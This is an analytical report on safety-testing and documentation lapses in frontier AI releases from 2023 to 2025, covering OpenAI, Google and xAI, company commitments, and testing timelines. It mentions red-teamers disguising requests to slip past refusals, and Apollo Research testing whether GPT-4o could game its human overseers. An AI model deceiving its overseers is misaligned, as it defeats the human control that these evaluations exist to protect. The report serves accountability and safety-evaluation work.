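# Safety testing and documentation lapses in the AI releases of spring 2025

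## Safety tests, safety reports and what companies had promised

Developers of large AI models usually test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it to the public, and then publish the results in a safety report. Between February and May 2025, several leading companies departed from this practice. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched its research tool Deep Research weeks before publishing a safety report, and launched GPT-4.1 without one. According to press reports, it also cut the testing time for another model, o3, to days. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a safety report three weeks later. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 3 without a safety report.

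The lapses came soon after the release of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that performed about as well as one of OpenAI's best at what looked like a fraction of the cost. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes critics who blamed a competitive rush to market. But some companies had fallen short in similar ways before DeepSeek-R1 existed, so the timing alone does not show whether its release contributed to the lapses.

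### From the end of training to release

During training, engineers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, and keep adjusting the later ones, for instance to make the model refuse harmful requests. Safety testing starts on one of these checkpoints, which may differ from the version that users get.

Many developers have published a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does if a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), an overview by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of the policies address when or how often to run tests.

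Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff first run automated tests in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each test, they set in advance a score that would suggest a dangerous level of ability. They compile the results in a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The panel can conclude that the model is below the dangerous level, call for safeguards, or ask for deeper tests by human experts. OpenAI's management then accepts or rejects the panel's recommendation. For major launches, the company promises to publish the scope of the tests, the results and its reasons for going ahead.

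OpenAI's framework covers an incremental update to an existing model only if the update brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability, and the Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. OpenAI arranges testing by outside bodies only where it judges that a launch warrants deeper tests, and "when available and feasible". This version of the framework dates from 15 April 2025, after the launches of that winter. Until then, OpenAI worked under a version from December 2023, which already provided for the advisory group, according to the summary in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents.

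The example of an invented model, Heron, shows the order of the steps and how long they take. Heron's developer freezes a checkpoint on a Monday and gives it to the internal safety team. In the first two weeks, the team runs automated tests, such as question sets on handling dangerous pathogens and exercises in which the model has to find a file hidden in a practice computer system. The team runs these tests on a variant of Heron that hasn't been trained to refuse, because a refusal would hide whether the model could do the task. Meanwhile, other staff red-team the ordinary version, which means they try to provoke harmful output. They disguise their requests, or pose as people with a legitimate need, and look for wordings that get past the refusals.

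Suppose Heron does much better than its predecessor on the pathogen questions. The developer brings in biologists, who spend weeks three to six working through realistic scenarios with the model. External testers such as METR, Apollo Research or the UK government's AI Security Institute have access during the same four weeks. In week seven, the safety team writes up its findings, a review panel makes its recommendation and the executives decide. Heron goes on sale at the start of week eight, and the developer publishes its safety report the same day.

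These durations are in line with the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The institute's staff estimated that light automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a write-up. Tests with some manual work would take another one to two weeks, and full expert testing would take several weeks.

Heron's developer could launch sooner in several ways, some with much worse drawbacks than others. It could begin testing on an earlier checkpoint. This drops no tests, but the results describe a slightly different model from the one on sale, so somebody has to repeat at least the important tests on the final version. It could skip the tests with biologists, which would save four weeks but remove the only tests that can show whether a high score on a question set means real help to someone making a weapon. Or it could launch first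 and write the report afterwards, which leaves the testing intact but leaves outsiders uninformed for a time. If the developer skips the expert and external tests and postpones the report, Heron can go on sale at the start of week three, five weeks early.

The developer could also keep the external testers but give them less time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe a range from no access before release to more than 20 business days. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, yet two external testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model, had less than a week. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses. They lack the time to design new tests,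 adapt old ones or repeat tests that failed for technical reasons, so they are more likely to miss a dangerous ability. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that long access also has drawbacks for the developer. Staff have to supervise it, it can delay the launch, and the model may change so much over 20 business days that the testers' results no longer describe the product.

### What a safety report lets outsiders check

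OpenAI and Anthropic call their safety reports system cards. Google and Meta publish model cards, which are often shorter and describe how a model was made, its limits and its safety tests. The contents matter more than the name, and they vary a great deal between reports.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, lists what such a report should contain. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues drew it up after consulting 23 experts. If the report on Heron stated only that the model scored below the level of concern on a biology test, a reader could not tell whether Heron lacked the knowledge, the testers made little effort to draw it out, or they tested a version that refused to answer. The reader would need to know which version the testers used, which safeguards were active and what methods they tried. The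 reader would also need the number and type of questions, the spread of scores between runs and the score of human experts on the same test.

Other items on the list concern the company's judgement. The report should state which result would have counted as dangerous, how long staff had to interpret the results before launch, and whether anyone seriously disagreed about what they meant. These details help an outsider see whether the test results could have stopped the release.

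McCaslin and colleagues stress that their standard rates the reporting, not the quality of the tests. Even with a good report, outsiders often cannot repeat a test, because the company ran it on a private version of the model or with private questions. If details would help an attacker, the standard recommends that the company show them to an independent body and publish that body's statement. Documentation still matters, because readers can interpret scores from a modified test only if the company explains the changes well. For the o3 report, for example, OpenAI changed a published multiple-choice test of laboratory knowledge to require open-ended answers, to make it harder and more realistic.

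The cases of 2025 involve four kinds of lapse. A company may drop or rush tests before releasing a model, publish its safety report after the public already has access, omit details that readers need to judge the tests, or publish no report at all. The documentation delay, used below to measure lateness, is the number of days between a model's first public availability and its first safety report. Companies may dispute the starting date. Google, for example, labels successive stages of release "experimental", "preview" and "general availability", though the public can use a model at any of them.

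Too little testing and missing or late reports can occur separately. A company can test a model thoroughly and publish nothing, or publish a long report on launch day about rushed tests. Anyone can check whether and when a report was published, but the time a company spent on testing usually becomes public only if the company, its staff or its external testers disclose it. Claims about too little testing therefore tend to rest on weaker evidence than claims about missing reports.

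### What the companies had promised

By early 2025, the large American developers had made public promises about testing and reporting on three occasions. The first was on 21 July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made commitments to the Biden administration (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). In item 6 of the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports were to include safety evaluations, covering dangerous capabilities as far as a company could responsibly disclose them, and the results of adversarial testing (red-teaming).

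The commitments apply only to models "within scope", meaning those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which at the time meant more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and their peers. Read literally, they don't require a company to publish a report on a model that only equals the best on the market or is weaker than the company's own flagship. They also set no deadline for a report.

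The G7 group of large economies followed in October 2023 with a code of conduct for AI developers, and Google was among the companies that agreed to comply with it, according to Nolan and Kahn. Action 1 of the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* calls for testing at several points, "in particular before deployment and placement on the market". Action 3 calls for transparency reports "for all new significant releases of advanced AI systems", with details of the safety evaluations and red-teaming results. A model therefore does not have to outperform every rival to fall under the code. However, the code does not define "significant", calls for companies to act in proportion to the risks, and sets no deadline.

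Sixteen companies, this time including xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Some press reports, including Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025), misdate the summit to February 2024. The UK government's press release of 22 May 2024, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, dates the signing to 21 May.

In paragraph I of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, reproduced by AGORA (2024), the signatories promise to assess the risks of their frontier models "across the AI lifecycle, including before deploying that model or system". They should also consider results from internal and external evaluations "as appropriate". In paragraph VIII they promise to explain how, "if at all", external actors such as governments and academics take part in assessing those risks. Under paragraph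 VII they also have a general duty to be publicly transparent, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. The signatories also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

The Seoul text defines frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", a wider class than the White House commitments cover. Companies promised in it to report publicly on capabilities and limitations, but it sets no deadline for a given model, so a late report is hard to call a breach of its wording. Silence about outside testers is easier to call one, because a company that used none could have said so. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* accordingly alleges an explicit breach only of paragraph VIII.

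All three sets of promises were voluntary, and laws requiring such reports came later. Companies kept the promises unevenly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), a study of sixteen companies that had signed the commitments by then, credits only five with reporting safety evaluations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### DeepSeek-R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before it answers. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) reports that it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning and mathematics tests. DeepSeek released it with open weights, so anyone could download, run and modify it for free. It also appeared to be very cheap, though the widely repeated figure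 of $5.6 million is DeepSeek's estimate for training V3, the earlier model from which it built R1, and some researchers doubted even that. This alarmed American companies because they had counted on money and advanced chips to keep them ahead, and the US government had restricted exports of such chips to China. DeepSeek's app went to the top of the App Store charts in the US and the UK, and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by 17%, a loss of nearly $600 billion in market value. OpenAI cut its prices twice within days and on 31 January released o3-mini, which Mercer and colleagues describe as a response to DeepSeek. They also mention a conjecture that the pressure would make OpenAI rush its next release, but they were writing in early February and thought it too soon to say.

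### Releases and safety reports, January to May 2025

Mercer and colleagues give the launch dates of DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Deep Research, and PauseAI gives both dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other dates are those on the companies' own announcements and documents.

| Release (2025) | Company | Model or product | First safety report | Documentation delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | None at launch | – |
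| 31 January | OpenAI | o3-mini | 31 January | 0 days |
| 2 February | OpenAI | Deep Research | 25 February | 23 days |
| 17 February | xAI | Grok 3 | None | – |
| 24 February | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February | 0 days |
| 27 February | OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 27 February | 0 days |
| 25 March | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental) | 16 April | 22 days |
| 5 April | Meta | Llama 4 | 5 April | 0 days |
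| 14 April | OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | None | – |
| 16 April | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini | 16 April | 0 days |
| 25 April | OpenAI | GPT-4o update, later withdrawn | None for the update | – |
| 22 May | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May | 0 days |

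## Lapses before DeepSeek-R1: GPT-4o and other releases of 2023 and 2024

The late and missing reports of spring 2025 were, on the whole, a change from earlier practice. From March 2023 until DeepSeek-R1 appeared on 20 January 2025, the large developers usually published a safety report on the day they launched a flagship model. But OpenAI, Google and xAI each made exceptions, and OpenAI employees were complaining about hurried tests well before R1.

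### GPT-4 and its six months of testing

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it with a system card on 14 March 2023. The company said it spent six months making the model safer before release, and that more than 50 outside experts took part in the red-teaming. In April 2025 the Financial Times also reported six months, citing people familiar with the work. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper anonymously that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper did not name the capabilities, but if this recollection is right, a team with only a week or two would have missed them.

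Even GPT-4 reached some users before OpenAI published its system card. Microsoft started opening its new Bing chatbot to the public on 7 February, five weeks before the card came out, and confirmed on GPT-4's launch day that the chatbot already ran on the model. Microsoft executives openly favoured testing products on the public. "You have to get it out and test it with people," Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president, told Axios that month, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

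### GPT-4o: one week for the final tests

OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, on 13 May 2024 (*Hello GPT-4o*, 2024). The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, adopted five months earlier. In July, the Washington Post (2024, reprinted in the Sun Journal) cited three anonymous people who said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry through the new tests because OpenAI's leaders had already fixed a launch date in May. The company had also invited employees to a party for the product before testing began, and one of the three complained that it had planned the party without knowing whether the model was safe.

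A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, gave the Post a milder account, also anonymously. He confirmed that the evaluations were done within a single week and called the timing "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. In April he had agreed with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests turned up anything alarming. His colleagues held practice runs in the weeks before the launch and had human evaluators standing by in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. They also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results.

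OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had held back some audio and visual features for further safety work and would allow more time in future.

In October, *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) gave a more troubling account. One source said that staff had nine days for safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish, and that safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, but this time she told them that the date could not move. The sources said that OpenAI chose 13 May to get ahead of Google, which was due to present new AI features at its developer conference on 14 May. OpenAI denied this and said that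 only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates.

The short testing period is well established, because a member of the team that ran the tests confirmed it. The two articles' anonymous sources may overlap, so they may not be independent. They also conflict with OpenAI's account on the important question of whether the tests were complete. The preparedness team's representative said they were, but Kahn and colleagues report that OpenAI had not entirely finished or verified its safety testing at launch and relied on a preliminary assessment that the model was safe.

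Whether a week was enough depends partly on how much the team already knew. The AI Security Institute estimates that a week is long enough for light automated tests but not for full expert testing. Thorough tests of a recent checkpoint can make up for a short final round if the results are far below the level of real danger. OpenAI had tested an earlier version, and according to the Post many employees expected GPT-4o to pass. But the company had promised in its framework to evaluate all its frontier models, and the fallback plan could work only if someone noticed and understood a bad result before 13 May. The warning to the Safety Advisory Group suggests that this was the weakest part of the process.

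### The system card of August 2024

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) is dated 8 August 2024, 87 days after the model's release. That documentation delay is almost four times the delay for Deep Research or Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025.

OpenAI could have published most of the GPT-4o card's text results on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy in May, when the public began using the model in text, because it needed them for its launch decision. But much of the card concerns the risks of voice mode, such as imitating a user's voice without permission, and most users could at first get only text from the model. That is a reason to count the delay from 30 July, when OpenAI opened voice mode to a small group of paying users, nine days before it published the card. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* treats the wait for voice as a further sign of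 haste, although a careful company would also hold back a feature that it had not finished testing.

In the card, OpenAI describes evaluations throughout training and "a final sweep before model launch", but does not say how long the sweep lasted. More than 100 outside red-teamers worked on successive versions of the model from early March until late June. GPT-4's six months are therefore hard to compare with GPT-4o's one week, which covers only the last round of tests under a framework that did not exist in 2023. Counting from the start of outside red-teaming, OpenAI spent about ten weeks on GPT-4o before launch, less than half the time it had for GPT-4.

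The Safety Advisory Group rated GPT-4o low risk for cybersecurity, for biological and other weapons, and for autonomy, three of the framework's four risk categories. With ten attempts at each hacking exercise, the model solved 19% of those at high-school level and 1% of those at professional level. In 100 trials, it never completed a task that required it to copy itself or acquire resources on its own. More time would probably not have changed these ratings, though OpenAI set the launch date before it had the final results.

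METR and Apollo Research tested GPT-4o only after OpenAI had released the text version, so their findings could not affect the launch. METR ran 86 tasks in areas including software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and found no significant increase in ability over GPT-4. Apollo Research tested for the skills a model would need to game its human overseers and thought it unlikely that GPT-4o could do so with catastrophic results. *GPT-4o System Card*, a commentary on OpenAI's document of the same name, says that testing after release was better than nothing but that testing before it would have been much better.

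The hurry may have mattered in the fourth category, persuasion. OpenAI compared GPT-4o's political articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers. The model was no more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons, which raised its rating from low to barely medium. A source told Kahn and colleagues that a safety researcher found after the launch that the rating might have to be high. Under the framework, OpenAI could not deploy a model that still rated high after safeguards. OpenAI replied that the higher scores came from a flaw in the later tests and that medium was correct. Outsiders cannot settle this disagreement because the card's section on persuasion includes only the medium rating and omits the later tests.

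### The scorecard that OpenAI had promised

OpenAI also drew criticism over GPT-4o for breaking a promise. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) committed the company to "maintain a dynamic (i.e., frequently updated) Scorecard" covering cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and autonomy. The company was to rate the model in each category both before and after safeguards.

At launch, OpenAI said only that GPT-4o did not score above medium in any category, so readers could not tell whether its rating for weapons, for example, was low or medium. By the framework's definitions, a model rated low is about as useful to a weapon-maker as a textbook or a search engine, while one rated medium gives existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat.

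Between 24 and 26 July, OpenAI added a "Risk Scorecard" to its GPT-4o page. It was marked "Updated May 8, 2024" and gave a single overall rating of medium, again with no breakdown. OpenAI published the ratings by category with the system card two weeks later, when it announced that it was publishing the card and the scorecard together.

The framework's wording is a weak defence for OpenAI. Its passages on the scorecard set no date and mention maintaining it, not publishing it. But the scorecard was one of three parts of a public document, and OpenAI wrote that it would use the scorecard to "indicate our current assessments". When it launched the smaller GPT-4o mini on 18 July, the company told readers that a system card and scorecard for GPT-4o were coming. It published both about twelve weeks after GPT-4o's launch.

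OpenAI later described the episode more favourably. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, it promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release" and named GPT-4o as the first example.

### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

Plaintiffs have challenged the testing of GPT-4o in court since August 2025. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, after their teenage son Adam, who had used ChatGPT for months, died by suicide. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they allege that Altman moved the launch forward to compete with Google and that this "made proper safety testing impossible". PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's ChatGPT-assisted death* reports their allegation that the launch was moved to 13 May, cutting months of planned evaluation to seven days. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against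 OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* reports that the Raines also accuse Altman of personally overruling safety staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. Kahn and colleagues heard instead that Murati refused the extra time, though she may have been passing on a decision of Altman's.

Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), both from June 2026, contain the same charge in almost the same words.

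The filings add less evidence than one might expect from their number. Both 2026 complaints quote the launch party remark that an anonymous source made to the Post two years earlier. In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines claim personal knowledge only of their own affairs and allege everything else "upon information and belief", standard wording for claims a plaintiff has yet to prove. Better evidence may emerge if OpenAI has to hand over internal documents about the launch.

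It is also unclear whether more time for the framework's tests would have prevented the harm that the Raines describe, because none of the framework's four risk categories covered emotional dependence or self-harm. OpenAI noticed a related problem in early testing, when some users wrote to the model as if they had formed a bond with it. In the system card, the company called these cases apparently benign and announced further study. A later launch would have allowed time for that study, but nobody has shown that OpenAI would have used the time that way.

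### OpenAI's o1 and earlier complaints about haste

OpenAI had promised to allow more time after GPT-4o. Four months later, on 12 September 2024, it released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, and staff had similar complaints. A source told Kahn and colleagues that some employees considered o1 too inconsistent and not safe enough to release. The source said Altman pushed for a quick launch because he wanted to show investors in the funding round then under way that OpenAI was still ahead. The team that makes a trained model more helpful and safer was still refining o1 weeks after the launch, although this work normally finishes before release.

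OpenAI answered with a statement from Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, two members of its board's safety committee, who called the evaluations rigorous and the release safe. Both oversaw the process, so they were well informed but also had a stake in defending it. METR had only a short time with o1-preview, but OpenAI published the model's system card on launch day, so a count of late reports does not include this case.

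Haste at OpenAI probably began before GPT-4o. The Washington Post reported that William Saunders, a research engineer who left in February 2024, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet shipping dates in a podcast. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's team on readiness for very advanced AI, left that October. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) quotes his argument that AI companies don't give safety the attention it deserves by default. Brundage wrote that private and public interests diverge, and that companies' difficulties in proving to rivals that they are keeping to a safety standard "further incentivize corner-cutting". He did not accuse OpenAI in particular, but he described this pressure three months before R1. The rivals and investors in the accounts of GPT-4o and o1 were American companies and their backers.

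### Gemini 2.0 Flash

Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash as an experimental model on 11 December 2024. Developers could use it immediately, and a chat version was open to users of the Gemini app. Google made the model generally available on 5 February 2025. On 3 April, 113 days after the experimental release and 57 days after general availability, TechCrunch reported that Google had still not published a model card for it.

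Whether this lapse predates R1 depends on when the card was due. If it was due when the public first got access, it was already 40 days late when DeepSeek released R1. If an experimental model does not yet need a card, Google had until 5 February, and the lapse began 16 days after R1. The first date fits the definition of documentation delay better, since the public could use the model from December. Even so, Google went without a card for longer after R1 than before it. Google can't have been reacting to R1 when it decided to release the model before documenting it, but it could have been when it decided to keep waiting.

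### Reports on time, and why there is no rate

Most flagship models of the period came with a report on the day of release or earlier. Google published technical reports with PaLM 2 in May 2023, Gemini 1.0 that December and Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024. Anthropic also published reports with Claude 2, Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as did Meta with Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, and OpenAI with GPT-4, o1-preview and the full version of o1.

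These documents varied in depth. Claude 2's model card is short, while Meta's paper on Llama 2 describes red-teaming by more than 350 people. Outside testing grew towards the end of the period. The British and American governments' AI safety institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its October 2024 release and o1 before its December release.

GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok 2, which appeared in August 2024 without a system card, bring the total to fourteen well-known releases. Three of the fourteen, or 21%, had late or missing reports. The figure depends heavily on what one counts. GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) and GPT-4o mini had no system cards of their own, and counting them as new models gives five lapses in sixteen releases, or 31%. Also dating GPT-4's release from the Bing chatbot gives six in sixteen, or 38%.

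The sample is also too small to estimate the lapse rate precisely. If the list of fourteen releases is right, and each release independently had the same probability of a lapse, three lapses would be compatible with an underlying rate between about 5% and 51%, at 95% confidence. The releases were not in fact independent, because the same few managers at each company decided on several of them. A change in spring 2025 would have to be very large to stand out against this baseline.

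The worst case before R1 was GPT-4o. OpenAI compressed the model's final tests and published the results 87 days late, though the report was detailed. Grok 2 had no system card, but xAI was new to such promises, having signed the Seoul commitments only three months earlier.

Lapses in testing time can't be counted even roughly. The public knows that OpenAI rushed the testing of GPT-4o and o1 because people at the company talked to reporters. Almost nothing comparable has come out about how long Google, Meta or xAI tested their models in 2023 and 2024, which may mean either that their staff had enough time or that they kept quiet.

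## OpenAI's o3: reports of testing cut to days

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, most recently for its new reasoning model o3. OpenAI released o3 five days later, along with a smaller model, o4-mini. It published a long system card the same day, so o3 does not appear in any count of late reports. The complaints were about how long the tests took, which version of the model they covered and what they left out.

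### What the newspaper reported and how OpenAI replied

Eight people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" for evaluations, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. They said testing had become less thorough, with less time and fewer resources. Some testers had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester called this reckless and said OpenAI should be growing more cautious. Windows Central quotes another remark from the Financial Times article, that testing had been more thorough when the technology mattered less.

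The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* gives the fullest account of two more technical claims. OpenAI had committed to testing for misuse by fine-tuning its models, which means training them further on specialised data. For example, staff could train a model on virology to see how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had run such tests only on older, less capable models. It also reported that OpenAI tested checkpoints and then kept developing the model before release, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

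OpenAI mainly disputed what these facts meant. It said automated tests had made the process more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also replied that no common standard requires fine-tuning, and that the company follows best practice and documents its methods openly. It described the checkpoints as nearly identical to the final models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI did not deny that some testers had only days.

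Eight sources are more than the Washington Post had for its account of GPT-4o's hurried tests. But all eight are anonymous, and it is unclear how many worked on o3. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and similar reports repeat the claims without sources of their own, so the wide coverage adds no evidence.

The contrast between months and days is also inexact because, as with GPT-4o, it compares all the safety work on GPT-4 with the time that particular testers had for their evaluations. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the company spent on o3 between the end of training and 16 April.

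### Announced in December, released in April

OpenAI had presented o3 on 20 December 2024, almost four months before its release. Simon Willison, a programmer who live-blogged the presentation, recorded o3's scores on ARC-AGI, a test made of visual puzzles. It reached 75.7% with a modest amount of computing power and 87.5% with a large amount, while OpenAI's o1 had reached at most 32%. If o3 existed in December, it seems odd that anyone had only days to test it in April.

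Part of the explanation is that OpenAI changed its plans. In February, Sam Altman wrote on X that the company would build o3 into GPT-5 instead of releasing it separately. About seven weeks later, on 4 April, he reversed this and announced that o3 would come out within a couple of weeks. OpenAI launched the model 12 days after that announcement.

The released model was also different from the December version. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzle test, reported in April that OpenAI had confirmed this. The released model used less computing power, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. It could also search the web, run code and edit images while reasoning.

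The two timescales are therefore compatible. OpenAI's staff could study versions of o3 from December onwards, while a tester who waited for a near-final version might get only a few days with it. How far this excuses the short windows depends on how much the model changed in its last weeks, because findings about an early version are useful only where they still hold for the later one.

### Which version the testers had

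In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) says it ran automated tests throughout training and on intermediate checkpoints, followed by "a final automated eval sweep on the launch candidates", the versions it expected to release. This largely answers the former employee's objection as it applies to the automated tests.

The objection is stronger for tests by people outside the company. Red-teamers who looked for weaknesses in how the model handles images worked with several "near final" checkpoints. OpenAI writes that outside testers received both early checkpoints and launch candidates, but its account of METR's work mentions only earlier checkpoints. METR's results are therefore evidence about a model similar to the one that users got.

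Nearly identical versions of a model can still differ in ways that matter. In the o1-preview system card, OpenAI (2024) reports that a version it called "near-final" solved 26.7% of high-school-level hacking exercises and 2.5% of professional-level ones, with 12 attempts at each exercise. The final version solved 43.0% and 7.3%.

The jump did no harm in that case. Even the higher scores were far below the level of concern, and a version without safety training had already done about as well, so OpenAI knew roughly what the final model might be able to do. The company also disclosed the difference, which supports its claim to document its methods openly. But a late gain of this size could change the rating of a model already close to a danger threshold. The American and British governments' testing institutes, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), similarly warned in their joint report on the full version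 of o1 that tests of an updated version might give different findings.

### What OpenAI tested

Unlike The Decoder, City AM reports that some researchers at OpenAI thought the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as biological weapons. The system card for o3 shows that OpenAI ran such tests, but not whether they were rigorous enough. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that neither o3 nor o4-mini reached the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or the ability to speed up AI research.

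In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI used four tests:

- On long questions about the five stages of making a biological weapon, versions that OpenAI had trained to answer even unsafe requests scored above 20% at every stage. The launch candidates refused to help with operational planning. OpenAI noted that the test was becoming too easy to be informative.
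- On 350 questions about failed virology experiments, both models beat the human average of 40%. So did older models such as GPT-4o, so this result says little about what was new in o3.
- On 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, 19 scientists with doctorates set the standard. Their median score was 42% and their consensus score 54%. Only one version, an o3 without refusals and with web access, beat the median, and none reached the consensus.
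- On questions about practical knowledge that people usually pick up only by working in the field, both models beat a score of 63%, which marks the 80th percentile of experts with doctorates. Neither beat the experts' consensus score of 80%.

OpenAI concluded that the models could help experts plan the reproduction of a known threat. It also repeated a warning from an earlier system card that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, and said it expected them to cross that threshold soon. Short testing matters most when models are this close to it, because a moderate underestimate of their abilities can lead to the wrong rating.

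In cybersecurity, o3 solved 89% of the high-school hacking exercises, 68% of the college-level ones and 59% of the professional ones, again with 12 attempts at each. GPT-4.5, released seven weeks earlier, had solved 2% of the professional exercises in a similar set, according to its system card (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI attributed o3's improvement over its earlier reasoning models to better use of tools and longer attempts.

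OpenAI kept o3 below High partly because of the results of a new, harder test. The model had to break into two simulated networks, one of which imitated the systems of a small online shop. No model completed either task alone or with hints about the rough order of steps. Both new models usually succeeded when OpenAI gave them part of the code for the solution. The company took this as a sign that the models could not yet carry out such an attack by themselves. It began to build harder tests because it expected later models to do better.

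The card shows that OpenAI did a good deal of testing, much of it automated, but does not state how long any of OpenAI's own tests took. It therefore neither confirms nor refutes the central claim that staff had only days for testing.

### The missing tests on fine-tuned models

The documents support the claim about fine-tuning better than any other claim. OpenAI writes that it tried several ways of bringing out the models' abilities, including extra training to create a "helpful-only" version. That training removes the tendency to refuse but adds no expertise. None of the biology results in the card comes from a model with extra training in biology. OpenAI cautions that all its scores are lower bounds and that more fine-tuning might bring out abilities it did not see.

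OpenAI had left the same gap in its earlier safety report on o3-mini. According to The Decoder, the company mentioned only that GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning, and gave no such result for newer models.

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to also run its evaluations on versions of its models fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse. It published the second version the day before it released o3. Fortune (2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized the new version for no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models. Omitting those tests therefore broke no rule that OpenAI still had on the day it released o3. The earlier promise did cover o1 and o3-mini, and it was still in place when the Financial Times published its article.

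There is a reasonable case for leaving these tests out. They need specialised data, outside experts and a lot of staff time, and most users of o3 have no way to train it on virology papers. When people can use a model only through OpenAI's servers, a version without refusals may come close to the worst realistic case. The case for omitting the tests is weaker if someone steals the model or if OpenAI lets customers fine-tune it. Charnock and colleagues likewise consider fine-tuning by outside testers most valuable where users can modify the model themselves. OpenAI's reply to the newspaper, that no standard requires such tests, was weak because the company had set itself this standard 16 months earlier.

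### What METR and Apollo Research found

METR tested whether o3 and o4-mini could carry out long tasks by themselves, such as writing and debugging software. The work took 15 days, during which OpenAI shared some of its internal results and helped interpret METR's results. METR measures ability by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini. Both models did better than any other public model and better than METR had projected from earlier trends.

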